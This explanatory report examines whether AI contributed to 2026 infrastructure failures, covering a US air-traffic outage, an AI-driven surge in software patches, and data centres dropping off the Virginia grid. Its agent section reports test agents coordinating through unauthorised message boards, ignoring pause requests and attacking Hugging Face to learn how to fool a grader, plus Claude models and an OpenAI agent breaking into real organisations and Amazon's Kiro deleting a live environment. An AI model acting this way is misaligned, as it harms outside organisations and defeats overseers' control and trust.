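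L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which the change from copper to fibre made worse. It said it had asked the manufacturer for a software change. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the router maker Juniper, said the device had worked as the installer configured it and that it had received no such request. Duffy also complained that L3Harris had not handed over its logs. L3Harris said FAA officials had been reading them at its headquarters since 14 November.

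Much of this could be true at once, since two routers can each work as configured but work badly together, and a faulty line can expose a weakness in the design. The parties mainly disagree about who should have foreseen the problem, and each has something to lose. Duffy is asking Congress for another $50.1 billion, L3Harris wants to keep its reputation as a contractor, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise's shares fell 4.5 per cent on the first trading day after the accident. An independent finding may take some time, because Duffy only asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris on 2 December. Accounts from the following days were still preliminary.

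President Trump and Duffy blamed the age of the system. They are partly right, since newer equipment could have absorbed the flood. But the flood started with new equipment, and the FAA switched off the new Juniper routers and went back to the old ones while it investigated. A mixture of old and new equipment may be more dangerous than either alone, and the network will have that mixture for years because its thousands of routers are being replaced one site at a time. Duffy says stopping the work would prolong the risk. That is a reasonable argument for finishing the upgrade, provided that L3Harris tests new routers together with the old ones still in use.

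### Suspicion of AI

Many people suspected AI before anyone knew the cause. On 10 November, three days before the ground stop, the FAA had launched SMART, an $875 million AI system that helps staff spot problems from weather, flight paths and staffing. House Democrats had asked for an audit of SMART in October because they worried it might invent safety-critical information or interfere with controllers' decisions. The homeland security secretary and the company that designed SMART denied any connection with the ground stop, according to The New Republic's *Trump Demands More Money to Fix Flight Issues*.

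Robert Mann, an airline consultant, also doubted that a single router could bring down a national network, but something similar had happened at Microsoft in January 2023. An engineer's command caused one router to send messages to all the others, which could not forward traffic properly while they recalculated their routes. Email, Teams and other services were unavailable for hours (ZDNET's *That big Microsoft 365, Teams, and Outlook outage*).

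It is fairly clear that the ground stop would have happened without SMART, because the technician would still have installed the router on a faulty line and the old routers would still have failed. The timing is weak evidence that SMART was to blame, because organisations now launch AI tools so often. If an organisation launches one every month, any failure has about a one in ten chance of falling within three days after a launch.

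The cluster of outages also made people look for a common cause. If 20 failures a year are big enough to count, and they happen at random, four would fall within five days about once in 18 years. With 50 a year, that would happen more than once a year. These estimates depend heavily on which failures count, and people tend to decide that afterwards. A few hours of slow payments at one bank might have attracted much less attention in a quieter week.

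### JPMorgan Chase and the NSA

JPMorgan Chase blamed its trouble on 16 November on a software bug in its own hardware systems and said there was no evidence that it was "cyber-related" (The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions*). Customers of other banks had delays sending money to or from Chase, but those banks' own systems and the payment network Zelle kept working. Transactions were back to normal by evening. An FBI official traced the disruption to software that the bank had released that morning, according to Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*. Neither explanation mentions a security patch, so an ordinary faulty release is the simplest reading for now.

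The NSA's case is different. In October 2026 the FBI, the NSA and CISA warned of two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites. Researchers had found the flaws with the help of AI. The agencies told organisations to install the fixes immediately or take the affected systems offline. On 17 November the NSA's internal network failed, and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said on television that some systems, including the NSA's, had not come back up after PHP patching (CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*).

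The NSA described a "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance". According to Information Age's *NSA outage raises questions over global IT failures*, Clayton told Congress the next day that the cause was "routine upgrades" and that he had no indication the November outages were related. The explanations are compatible, since an agency can install an urgent patch during scheduled maintenance. It is less clear how rushed the work was. The public warning was almost four weeks old by then, though Clayton dated the PHP update to about ten days earlier. Several unnamed sources gave CBS News the same account as Clayton, but no published investigation settles the matter.

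If Clayton's first explanation is right, AI probably affected the timing of the NSA outage. Without AI, the PHP flaws might have stayed hidden for years, and the agency would have had no reason to patch them that month. But computers that fail to restart after a patch are an old problem, so AI would have increased the number of failures that start without creating a new way for systems to fail.

Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee, went further and thought the rush to fix flaws probably explained the recent outages in general, according to Business Standard. That explanation doesn't fit what later emerged about Microsoft, whose defective fix was four months old, or the FAA, whose technician was replacing a router. Warner may still be right that the rush is dangerous.

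### More flaws, more patches

Microsoft's monthly releases show how quickly the number of fixes has grown. *同比增 1860.32%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists 63 flaws that Microsoft fixed in November 2025 and 1,235 in November 2026. The security firm Qualys also counted more than 1,200, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age* (2026). Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives 1,093. That is 142 fewer than IT之家's count, which matches the number of flaws in Microsoft's Edge browser, so the lower count seems to leave those out.

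The growth is recent. From January to May 2026 Microsoft fixed 556 flaws, only 15 per cent more than in the same months of 2025. It fixed 622 in July and 1,411 in October, and the October figure was higher than the total for 2025. Microsoft attributes the increase to AI, including its own system for searching code. In July it had warned customers to expect many more patches (Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (2026)).

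The proposed link with outages is that AI finds more flaws, so suppliers release more urgent patches. Attackers can study a patch to work out what it fixes, so operators rush to install it and have less time to check that it works with everything else on their network. Yuval Itzchakov, a co-founder of the company A Security, said that emergency patches reach core infrastructure within hours, often without full testing, and change components that everything else depends on. His company sells automated attack tools for testing defences, so it benefits from alarm about flaws, but security teams report the same strain. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) explains that many of them test updates one by one before installing them. That takes far longer with 1,400 fixes than with 60.

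Some organisations had too few people to patch flaws even before the surge. Rob Joyce, a former NSA cybersecurity director, warned in 2025 that much technology is too old for its makers to support, or belongs to organisations without staff to install patches (SC Media's *AI identifying weakness is only part of challenge*). Similarly, few programmers could still change the old benefit systems in 2020. CISA, which helps others decide what to fix, has lost more than 1,000 employees since the second Trump administration began.

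### How likely is a bad patch?

The risk from many patches builds up in the same way as the risk from many attackers. Suppose each fix independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing an outage, a figure invented for illustration. The chance of at least one outage is then 6 per cent with 60 fixes and 70 per cent with 1,200. If haste doubles the risk per fix, the chance with 1,200 fixes rises to 91 per cent. A risk that an operator could ignore at last year's volume of fixes might therefore cause regular outages at this year's.

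The example probably overstates the increase, because suppliers bundle fixes together. In November 2026, 174 flaws in Microsoft Office needed only seven updates, and nine flaws in Exchange Server needed one, according to Splashtop's *November 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026). If the main danger comes from installing an update and restarting the machine, the number of updates matters more than the number of flaws. An organisation that installs 30 updates with a 0.1 per cent risk each has a 3 per cent chance of an outage. But if the danger comes from each changed line of code, bundling doesn't reduce it, and an update with 25 fixes is about 25 times as risky as an update with one. Both probably contribute to the risk. The example probably also overstates the increase because no organisation uses all of Microsoft's products, and many bad patches would break one program rather than a whole network.

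A disadvantage of bundling is that an operator who removes a faulty update also removes the other 24 fixes in it, which reopens flaws that attackers may now know about.

For infrastructure, the worst case is a bad patch that many operators install in the same week. When governments tell everyone to fix the same component at once, they also make it more likely that many systems will fail from the same cause. None of the November outages was a failure of this kind. The PHP fixes went to systems around the world, but the NSA is the only large organisation that an official has publicly said lost a network because of them. Smaller failures could easily have gone unreported.

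### The attacks that patches prevent

Slower patching would avoid some outages but leave flaws open for longer. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026, of which attackers were known to have used 1,363, or about 1.4 per cent. CISA's stricter list of exploited flaws had gained 217 entries by early November. Some attacks go undetected, and some flaws stay unused only because operators patched them quickly, so these figures understate how many flaws attackers would use if everyone waited.

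A rough calculation shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose that installing a patch at once, instead of testing it for two weeks, adds a 0.1 per cent chance of a one-day outage. The expected downtime is 0.001 days, or about a minute and a half. Suppose also that a successful attack would stop the organisation's computers for ten days, as NotPetya did at Maersk, and that attackers who use a flaw reach 1 per cent of organisations in those two weeks. If attackers are already using the flaw, waiting adds 0.1 days of expected downtime, or 2.4 hours, and the organisation should clearly patch at once. If it is an average flaw with a 1.4 per cent chance of being useful to attackers, waiting adds about two minutes, hardly more than patching at once does.

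So an operator should install a few patches very quickly and has time to test most of the others first. Security specialists give similar advice. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra advised customers in October to start with the 26 Microsoft flaws that CISA had listed as exploited that year. Suppliers' severity ratings are a poor substitute for a list of exploited flaws. In November, attackers were known to be using only one Microsoft flaw, which was in Outlook. Microsoft rated it "moderate" and rated more than 60 others "critical".

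AI could change this balance if it helps attackers turn a newly published patch into a working attack within hours. They would then exploit a larger share of flaws, and spending two weeks testing a patch would become more dangerous. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, expects AI to help defenders more than attackers, even though she thinks installing several patches at once probably caused the NSA's outage. She is now a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, but her view fits the size of the known losses. The NSA said its critical work continued during the outage, so it probably lost far less than NotPetya's victims.

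Deciding when to patch is harder for a utility than for an office. A utility may be able to restart its email server at night, but its control system often has to keep running, and a failed restart could stop the pumps. It is therefore more important to test patches for the control system, and to disconnect it from the internet so that waiting is less dangerous. The utility also needs a way to operate manually if the patch goes wrong.

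The surge may not last. Much of it comes from flaws that had accumulated in old code for decades, and each fix by a supplier removes one. This is why Schneier expected AI to favour defenders in the long run. Microsoft's count fell slightly from October to November, but one month is little evidence, and nobody knows how many flaws remain. Programmers are also writing new code faster with AI, and some of it will need patches too.

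## AI agents that damaged or broke into live systems unasked

At Monterrey, a person chose the target and AI did much of the work. Between April and July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computers of outside organisations without anyone at either company intending it. The damage so far has been slight, but these intrusions are the strongest candidate for a new way for infrastructure to fail, because they needed no hostile person.

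### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had left off many of the safeguards it applies for customers, to see what the models could do.

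OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of these agents discovered an unauthorised way to leave one another messages. Those agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave the three researchers access but did not pay them.

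Over the weekend of 11 and 12 July the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and collected passwords and keys for internal systems. About 95 per cent of the agents used a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

The agents divided up the work. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments posted on the message board while it was active, and the agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Some deliberately spoiled their own tests to gather information for the others. The agents also duplicated work and ignored requests to pause. GovAI considered coordination the main constraint on a very large attack on the grid, and here hundreds of agents coordinated for days with nobody directing them. But they had only one company to attack and didn't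 have to understand a physical process.

### What the agents were after

The agents were trying to pass their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Many of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible, because ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be attacked in the intended way.

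Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. But they had also read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would check how they got each answer. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked so they could fool it. Early accounts, such as Fortune (2026), reported that the agents were looking for the answers, and OpenAI still lists looking up solutions as a main cause. Wijk and colleagues' explanation fits the later stages better, because by then most of the agents had the right answer. OpenAI's version of the grader never checked how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

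Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That is only partly reassuring, because agents can cause damage unintentionally. By 4 July, before the attack on Hugging Face began, heavy use by agents had knocked out a server inside OpenAI that supplied software to its research systems.

Of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. Some agents wrote that the attack was clearly unethical and left. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. A company that runs many agents together therefore can't count on each agent's judgement as a separate safeguard.

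Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. They checked the outline of events against samples of the original messages, so their figure for the number of agents is more reliable than their explanation of why the agents acted as they did.

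### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its security system uses a language model to sort alerts, and several alerts together pointed to a break-in. The company closed the way in, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still did not know whose agents were responsible. It had found no tampering with the models and datasets that the public uses.

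An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents, which had by then gained full control of a group of the company's research computers. OpenAI began stopping the tests that day and linked them to the attack on Hugging Face the next day. The attack had largely died down a week earlier, partly because many of the agents, including those coordinating it, had reached the end of their runs.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier warning signs. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board, but the leaders who dealt with the July server failure did not know how much this mattered. They had the server rebuilt, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. FirstEnergy's IT staff made a similar mistake in 2003, when they restarted a server without asking the control room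 whether the alarms were working again.

OpenAI believes its system for monitoring models' written reasoning, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The company made this estimate afterwards, when it knew what to look for, so the system might have performed worse at the time.

When Hugging Face investigated the attack, it tried to analyse the records with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A water utility under attack could have its requests blocked too, even with a working internet connection, which gives it another reason to keep a local model ready.

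### Anthropic's three incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude had broken into three real organisations across six runs. The cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that provided the test environment. Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open.

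In the most serious case, the invented target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from the company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to go further into the company's network. An internal research model broke into the third organisation.

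The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real in all four of its runs and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded again that everything was simulated. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped. Anthropic thinks this may show improvement from one model to the next, but three incidents in three different tests can hardly establish a trend.

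Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in Claude's aims. The company has a stake in this interpretation, but false instructions do explain much of what happened, although they explain Opus 4.7's behavior least well.

Infrastructure operators may worry more that the victims failed to notice. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected anything, although the earliest incident dates from April and Claude used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. Small water utilities have the same weaknesses and usually fewer security staff.

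Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but a rate per task means little without the number of tasks. Suppose 3,000 utilities each gave AI agents 100 tasks a day, and ordinary safeguards made an unwanted intrusion a hundred times less likely. (OpenAI measured a larger reduction in its own models when it tested them with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls.) There would still be an unwanted intrusion about every eight days. That estimate is surely too high for routine maintenance, because Anthropic's incidents all began with an instruction to break into something.

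### The Medicare portal

The Australian case did less harm than the attack on Hugging Face, but it is harder to attribute to the test because the agent had an ordinary research task and no instruction to attack anything. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the Australian case as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

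Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, on 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia). The agent was researching public spending on medicine and had first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. After breaking into the portal, it read internal files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

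Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The portal was an old system, separate from the one that handles Medicare, and mainly gave researchers access to aggregate figures. Marles also described the agent's contact with other government websites as entirely normal. That description seems too generous given the later account of a failed attempt to access the health institute's non-public data.

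The Australian government had not noticed the intrusion. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs, but did not report it until 10 September, when it emailed an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff there saw the email a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent, almost three months after the intrusion. An agent that had damaged something would probably have been noticed sooner, but one that had only changed a setting might not have been.

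Australia plans an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report such incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. This would shorten the delay between finding an intrusion and reporting it, but OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find this one.

The case shows that an agent can start an intrusion when it meets a refusal during an ordinary task. This agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, so the case doesn't show how often customers' agents do this.

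### Amazon's coding agent

An agent can also cause an outage using access its owner gave it. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that a service at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, had been down for 13 hours in December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a live system. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

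Amazon replied that the fault was human. An employee's account had wider permissions than it should have, and the company argued that the same thing could have happened with any other tool or with commands typed by hand. The interruption affected one service in one region in China, a tool that shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud. Websites and databases that run on the cloud kept working.

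Both accounts could be true, because the permissions explain how Kiro was able to delete the environment but not why it did. An engineer with the same access might have done the same, though one who knew that customers were using the service would probably have looked for a smaller repair first. Amazon later required a second person to review this kind of access, a precaution that works for both people and agents.

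### The Morris worm and Knight Capital

Software caused damage that nobody intended long before AI agents existed. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that he intended to spread quietly across the early internet. The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, but Morris feared that administrators would defeat this check with a false reply, so he had it install itself one time in seven regardless. That rate was far too high, and copies piled up until machines became unusable. The worm is usually estimated to have reached about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet. A friend of Morris sent out instructions for stopping it, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late.

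Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, had installed new trading software on only seven of eight servers. On 1 August 2012, new orders reaching the eighth server activated an old function that the company had stopped using years before. The function sent millions of unwanted orders into the market in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before trading opened. It also found that staff made matters worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly.

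Software was therefore causing fast, large-scale, unintended harm long before the agent incidents of 2026. Knight lost more money than anyone is known to have lost in those incidents, and the worm disabled a far larger share of the internet than they did. People who think AI only extends an old dependence can reasonably argue that companies once again connected powerful software to live systems without enough supervision.

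The AI agents differed from the earlier software in how they responded to obstacles. Knight's program repeated one mistake until people stopped it. The worm is a closer comparison because it tried several ways into a machine in turn, but Morris had written each of them in advance. Once administrators had closed them all, it could no longer spread. OpenAI removed the agents' message board when it rebuilt its server in July, but by 8 July agents had created another using a different method. The Medicare agent moved on to a second organisation after the first turned it away.

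This behavior has a partial precedent. OpenAI recalls a program from about ten years ago that learned to score in a boat-racing game by circling to hit the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting the reward for a task in a way the designer did not intend. That program could exploit only the rules of its game, but an agent that can write code and reach a network can exploit any weak system it finds there, including systems that belong to other people.

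In Perrow's theory of accidents, small faults combine by chance, but an agent that is stuck on a task may search for such combinations. Suppose a system has 1,000 possible pairs of small faults and only one pair opens a dangerous path. If chance produces one pair a week, the dangerous one will turn up about once every 19 years on average. An agent that tries a different pair every minute will find it within 17 hours. Real searches are less orderly, but OpenAI's agents did combine several flaws that nobody had known about.

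An AI agent working around obstacles to reach its goal therefore does seem to be a new way for a failure to start. It adds more than speed, though speed and the number of agents made it far more effective. The evidence comes from a handful of incidents, nearly all with weakened safeguards, and it concerns only how a failure starts. None of these incidents set off a cascade in someone else's systems or left a victim unable to recover.

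### How much equipment does AI control?

None of the incidents took down an essential service. Losing Hugging Face, a statistics portal or a tool for tracking cloud spending does not cut off anyone's water or power. No agent is known to have reached physical equipment in any of these cases.

This is partly because AI still controls little of that equipment. Automatic controllers have run pumps, valves and power stations for decades, but most follow fixed rules. A smaller number learn from data and work within narrow limits. Google first used AI to recommend cooling settings for its data centres, and in 2018 announced that the system was applying them directly in some buildings. The ordinary control system checks each setting against safety limits, and staff can take over at any time. In 2022 the Japanese company Yokogawa reported that a learning system had run part of a chemical plant for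 35 days. Such systems can choose a bad setting, but they cannot write a program or look for a way into another network.

Utilities seem to use language models mostly for advice, though there appears to be no full count of where the models do more. Direct control of equipment by AI may become more common, since Anthropic has begun previewing a standard that lets AI agents operate physical devices in research labs and factories.

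AI can also end up controlling infrastructure when it is only meant to write software or give advice. Kiro, a tool for writing software, could stop a service because the software it worked on ran that service. A water company could keep AI away from its pumps and still let an agent maintain the program that starts them. A tired operator who accepts every recommendation, as in Thapa and colleagues' hypothetical example, has in practice handed control to the AI.

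The consultancy Gartner predicted in February 2026 that misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Gartner sells advice on such risks, and it gave no probability that anyone could check. The wording is also vague about what would count as a shutdown, so Gartner could claim to have been right if an AI system caused a ground stop of a few hours, like the one in November 2026, even though that would be an outage far short of a collapse. The focus on misconfiguration is sensible, since wrong settings contributed to both Anthropic's incidents and Amazon's. But shutting down a whole country's infrastructure would require AI to control much more equipment than it appears to now, or to disable something that many operators depend on.

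In December 2025 the US agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and partners in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on AI in operational technology. They advise operators to consider whether a task needs AI, to keep people responsible for decisions, and to make sure the plant can run safely when the AI fails or staff switch it off. They also say language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions. The guidance is voluntary, and a small utility may have nobody qualified to apply it to a product it has bought.

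The agencies prefer that the plant send data out to the AI and that the AI have no standing connection back in, a recommendation that looks more important after the events of July 2026. Operators can enforce this with software or with hardware that physically carries data in only one direction. OpenAI had tested the software barriers around its agents and believed they worked. A one-way device would be much harder for an agent to get around, although it could not stop an operator from carrying out the AI's bad advice by hand.

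## Data centres that drop off the grid together

AI can strain a power grid without controlling any grid equipment, because its data centres use so much electricity. The familiar worry is that demand will outgrow the supply of power stations. A more unusual danger is that many data centres can stop drawing power at the same instant.

### Six voltage dips in Virginia

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia, an area crowded with data centres, and caused a short circuit. Protective equipment disconnected the line and then tried several times to reconnect it, which is normal practice because many faults clear by themselves. This fault persisted, so each attempt caused another short circuit. In its January 2025 *Incident Review*, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability rules for the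 continent's grids, counted six short circuits in 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but they cut local voltage to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

About 1,500 MW of demand dropped off the grid, all of it from data centres that had switched themselves to backup power. The utility's equipment worked correctly and disconnected no customers. When the voltage dips, a data centre's batteries or flywheels take over instantly. Most battery systems return to the grid soon after the voltage recovers. But some data centres also count the dips, and after a set number, typically three in a minute, they stay on backup until someone reconnects them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and at that moment about 1,260 MW left the grid and stayed off for hours.

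The reconnection attempts and the dip counters each made sense, but nobody had designed them to work together. Going by NERC's timings, if every attempt after the first had come 45 seconds later, three dips would never have occurred within one minute.

### Why too little demand is a problem

Generators have to produce almost exactly as much power as customers use. If a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal 60 hertz. If demand disappears, they speed up and the frequency rises. Equipment disconnects to avoid damage when the frequency moves too far from normal, so a large enough surplus could shut down power stations and cause a shortage. Losing demand also raises the voltage, because lightly loaded lines push it up, as they did in Spain before the 2025 blackout.

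In Virginia the frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and settled in about four minutes. The voltage reached 7 per cent above normal. Within seven minutes operators brought it down by disconnecting nine capacitor banks, which raise voltage, according to a presentation by Dominion, the local utility, in NERC's *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference* (2026). No homes or businesses lost power, and NERC judged that neither the frequency nor the voltage had reached a risky level. NERC was more concerned that grid planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station but not for losing this much demand at once.

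Frequency is probably the smaller worry on a grid this large. If it rises in proportion to the demand lost, it would reach 61.2 hertz only after a loss of about 38,000 MW. Voltage is more dangerous because it depends on local conditions, and data centres tend to be built close together.

### The larger event of July 2026

Dominion had several more such events over the next year and a half, each between 500 and 1,700 MW. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, another 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia failed, and about 3,800 MW of data-centre demand left the grid. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the surrounding region, called it the largest such event in its history. Total demand on PJM's grid fell by nearly 4 per cent.

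Demand dropped in two waves. When the line failed, data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup. This raised the voltage, which made others using 1,099 MW switch as well. (The two waves add up to more than the net loss, perhaps because some demand had already returned.) The second wave was a short cascade. In the branching model, each megawatt lost in the first wave led to the loss of about 0.37 more, well below the threshold of 1. That figure could be higher if the voltage started high or if there were more data centres in the same area.

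PJM told power stations to produce less and brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes. NERC's standards allow 30 minutes. PJM reported no significant effect on reliability.

Dominion's measurements suggest that the problem can be fixed. In the earlier events, some data centres stayed on the grid throughout, no matter how close they were to the fault, and buildings owned by the same company reacted differently to similar dips. Their behaviour therefore depended on design and settings, which owners can change.

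### The Blue Cut fire

Solar farms had the same weakness a decade ago. On 16 August 2016 the Blue Cut fire, in the mountains east of Los Angeles, caused 15 faults on high-voltage lines. After one of them, about 1,200 MW of solar generation stopped over a wide area, according to ESIG's *Recent Bulk Power System Disturbances Involving Solar PV*. As in Virginia, the grid's protective equipment had cleared the fault normally.

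The cause was the inverters, which convert the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current of the grid. Some wrongly detected a dangerous change in frequency during the brief disturbance. Others were set to stop whenever the voltage went more than 10 per cent above or below normal, as ESIG's *The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW* explains. NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018) lists 26 solar sites and ten inverter makers. This was a common-mode failure, like the CrowdStrike outage, but buying from different suppliers gave no protection because the suppliers had made similar choices.

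NERC warned the industry, but similar failures followed in October 2017 and in April and May 2018. In 2021 a fault in West Texas cut output by 1,178 MW at solar sites up to 200 miles away, according to pv magazine USA's *Solar inverter reactions to forest fires analyzed* (2022). In 2019 PJM and its members adopted voluntary guidelines for "ride-through", which means staying connected during a brief disturbance. Mandatory standards came later, and NERC was already revising its ride-through standard in July 2026, according to Mali and Davis (2026) in *Reliability Compliance Update*.

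The solar case shows that standards can address this kind of fault, but that the fault can recur for years while the rules are voluntary. Without mandatory rules, data centres may be slower to change than solar farms, because a data centre that switches to its batteries keeps working, while a solar farm that disconnects can't sell power. Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems at Amazon Web Services and was giving his own views, writes in POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that a switch to batteries costs the owner nothing, while computers losing power "costs everything". He adds that companies copied the same designs across their sites, so their data centres tend to disconnect together.

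### New rules for large computing loads

NERC began with an advisory alert in September 2025, which asked grid companies how they dealt with large loads. The answers covered about 33,300 MW of working data centres, and the companies' models could not predict how 77 per cent of that demand would behave in a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*.

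On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, the highest level and only the third in its history (Climate Solutions Law, *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*). NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) gives grid companies seven tasks, including modelling data centres properly, testing them before they start up and installing equipment to record how they behave during a fault. Companies had to report their progress by August but faced no penalty for ignoring the advice.

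On 16 July, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards by the end of the year, according to POWER's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*. Under the three drafts that Meier (2026) summarises in *NERC Computational Load Update*, data-centre owners would have to supply data for grid studies, follow operators' instructions and record disturbances. NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November, as Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*.

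These first standards do not require data centres to stay connected during a voltage dip, though PJM expects NERC to add that requirement in 2027. The standards may also miss some sites. NERC's earlier criteria would have covered sites of 20 MW or more, but the version that went to a final ballot covers only sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). Forty sites of 45 MW each would be exempt, although together they use more power than the grid lost in 2024. Dominion says its large data centres connect at lower voltages, so the rules might not cover some of the Virginia sites either, depending on how NERC applies the voltage limit.

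Some grid operators are moving faster. PJM proposed that large computing loads should return to at least 90 per cent of their earlier consumption within two seconds of the voltage recovering (Egan and Choi, 2026, *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements*). A rule like that would probably have prevented the hours-long loss in 2024. A similar rule took effect in Texas in August 2026, but it exempts data centres that were already operating or had approval to start up by 14 November 2025. If other regions copy the exemption, the sites that have dropped off the grid so far could keep doing so.

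Retrofitting at least some equipment at older sites looks feasible. Schneider Electric, which makes backup power systems, told NERC's conference that a software update would let several of its models draw on the grid and the battery together during a moderate dip. After a deeper but brief dip, the updated systems return to 90 per cent of normal power within 0.3 seconds. With the older software, they wait a second and then take about ten more to return. Savalia warns that other sites need design changes that take years, and that some existing equipment cannot ride through dips at all.

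The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told SAN that the rules should not single out one industry. It has a point, because other loads behave the same way. Nearly all the events that the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, recorded from 2023 to early 2026 involved cryptocurrency mines, and a few involved other industrial sites, including oil and gas. ERCOT started with computing loads because they are growing fastest and are unusually sensitive to voltage. It plans rules for other large loads later.

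### How much of the demand is AI?

Grid operators don't seem to know what share of data-centre demand comes from AI. NERC puts AI, cloud storage and cryptocurrency mining in one category. In its May alert, it told planners to start asking each site how it divides its power among such uses, which suggests they don't already have the figures. The share would also change over time, since an owner can convert a building from storage to AI training.

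Virginia would probably have had this problem without AI, though later or on a smaller scale. Without AI, the July 2026 event would have involved about 3,000 MW if AI accounted for a fifth of the demand that disappeared, or 1,900 MW if it accounted for half. Either would still be larger than the 2024 event.

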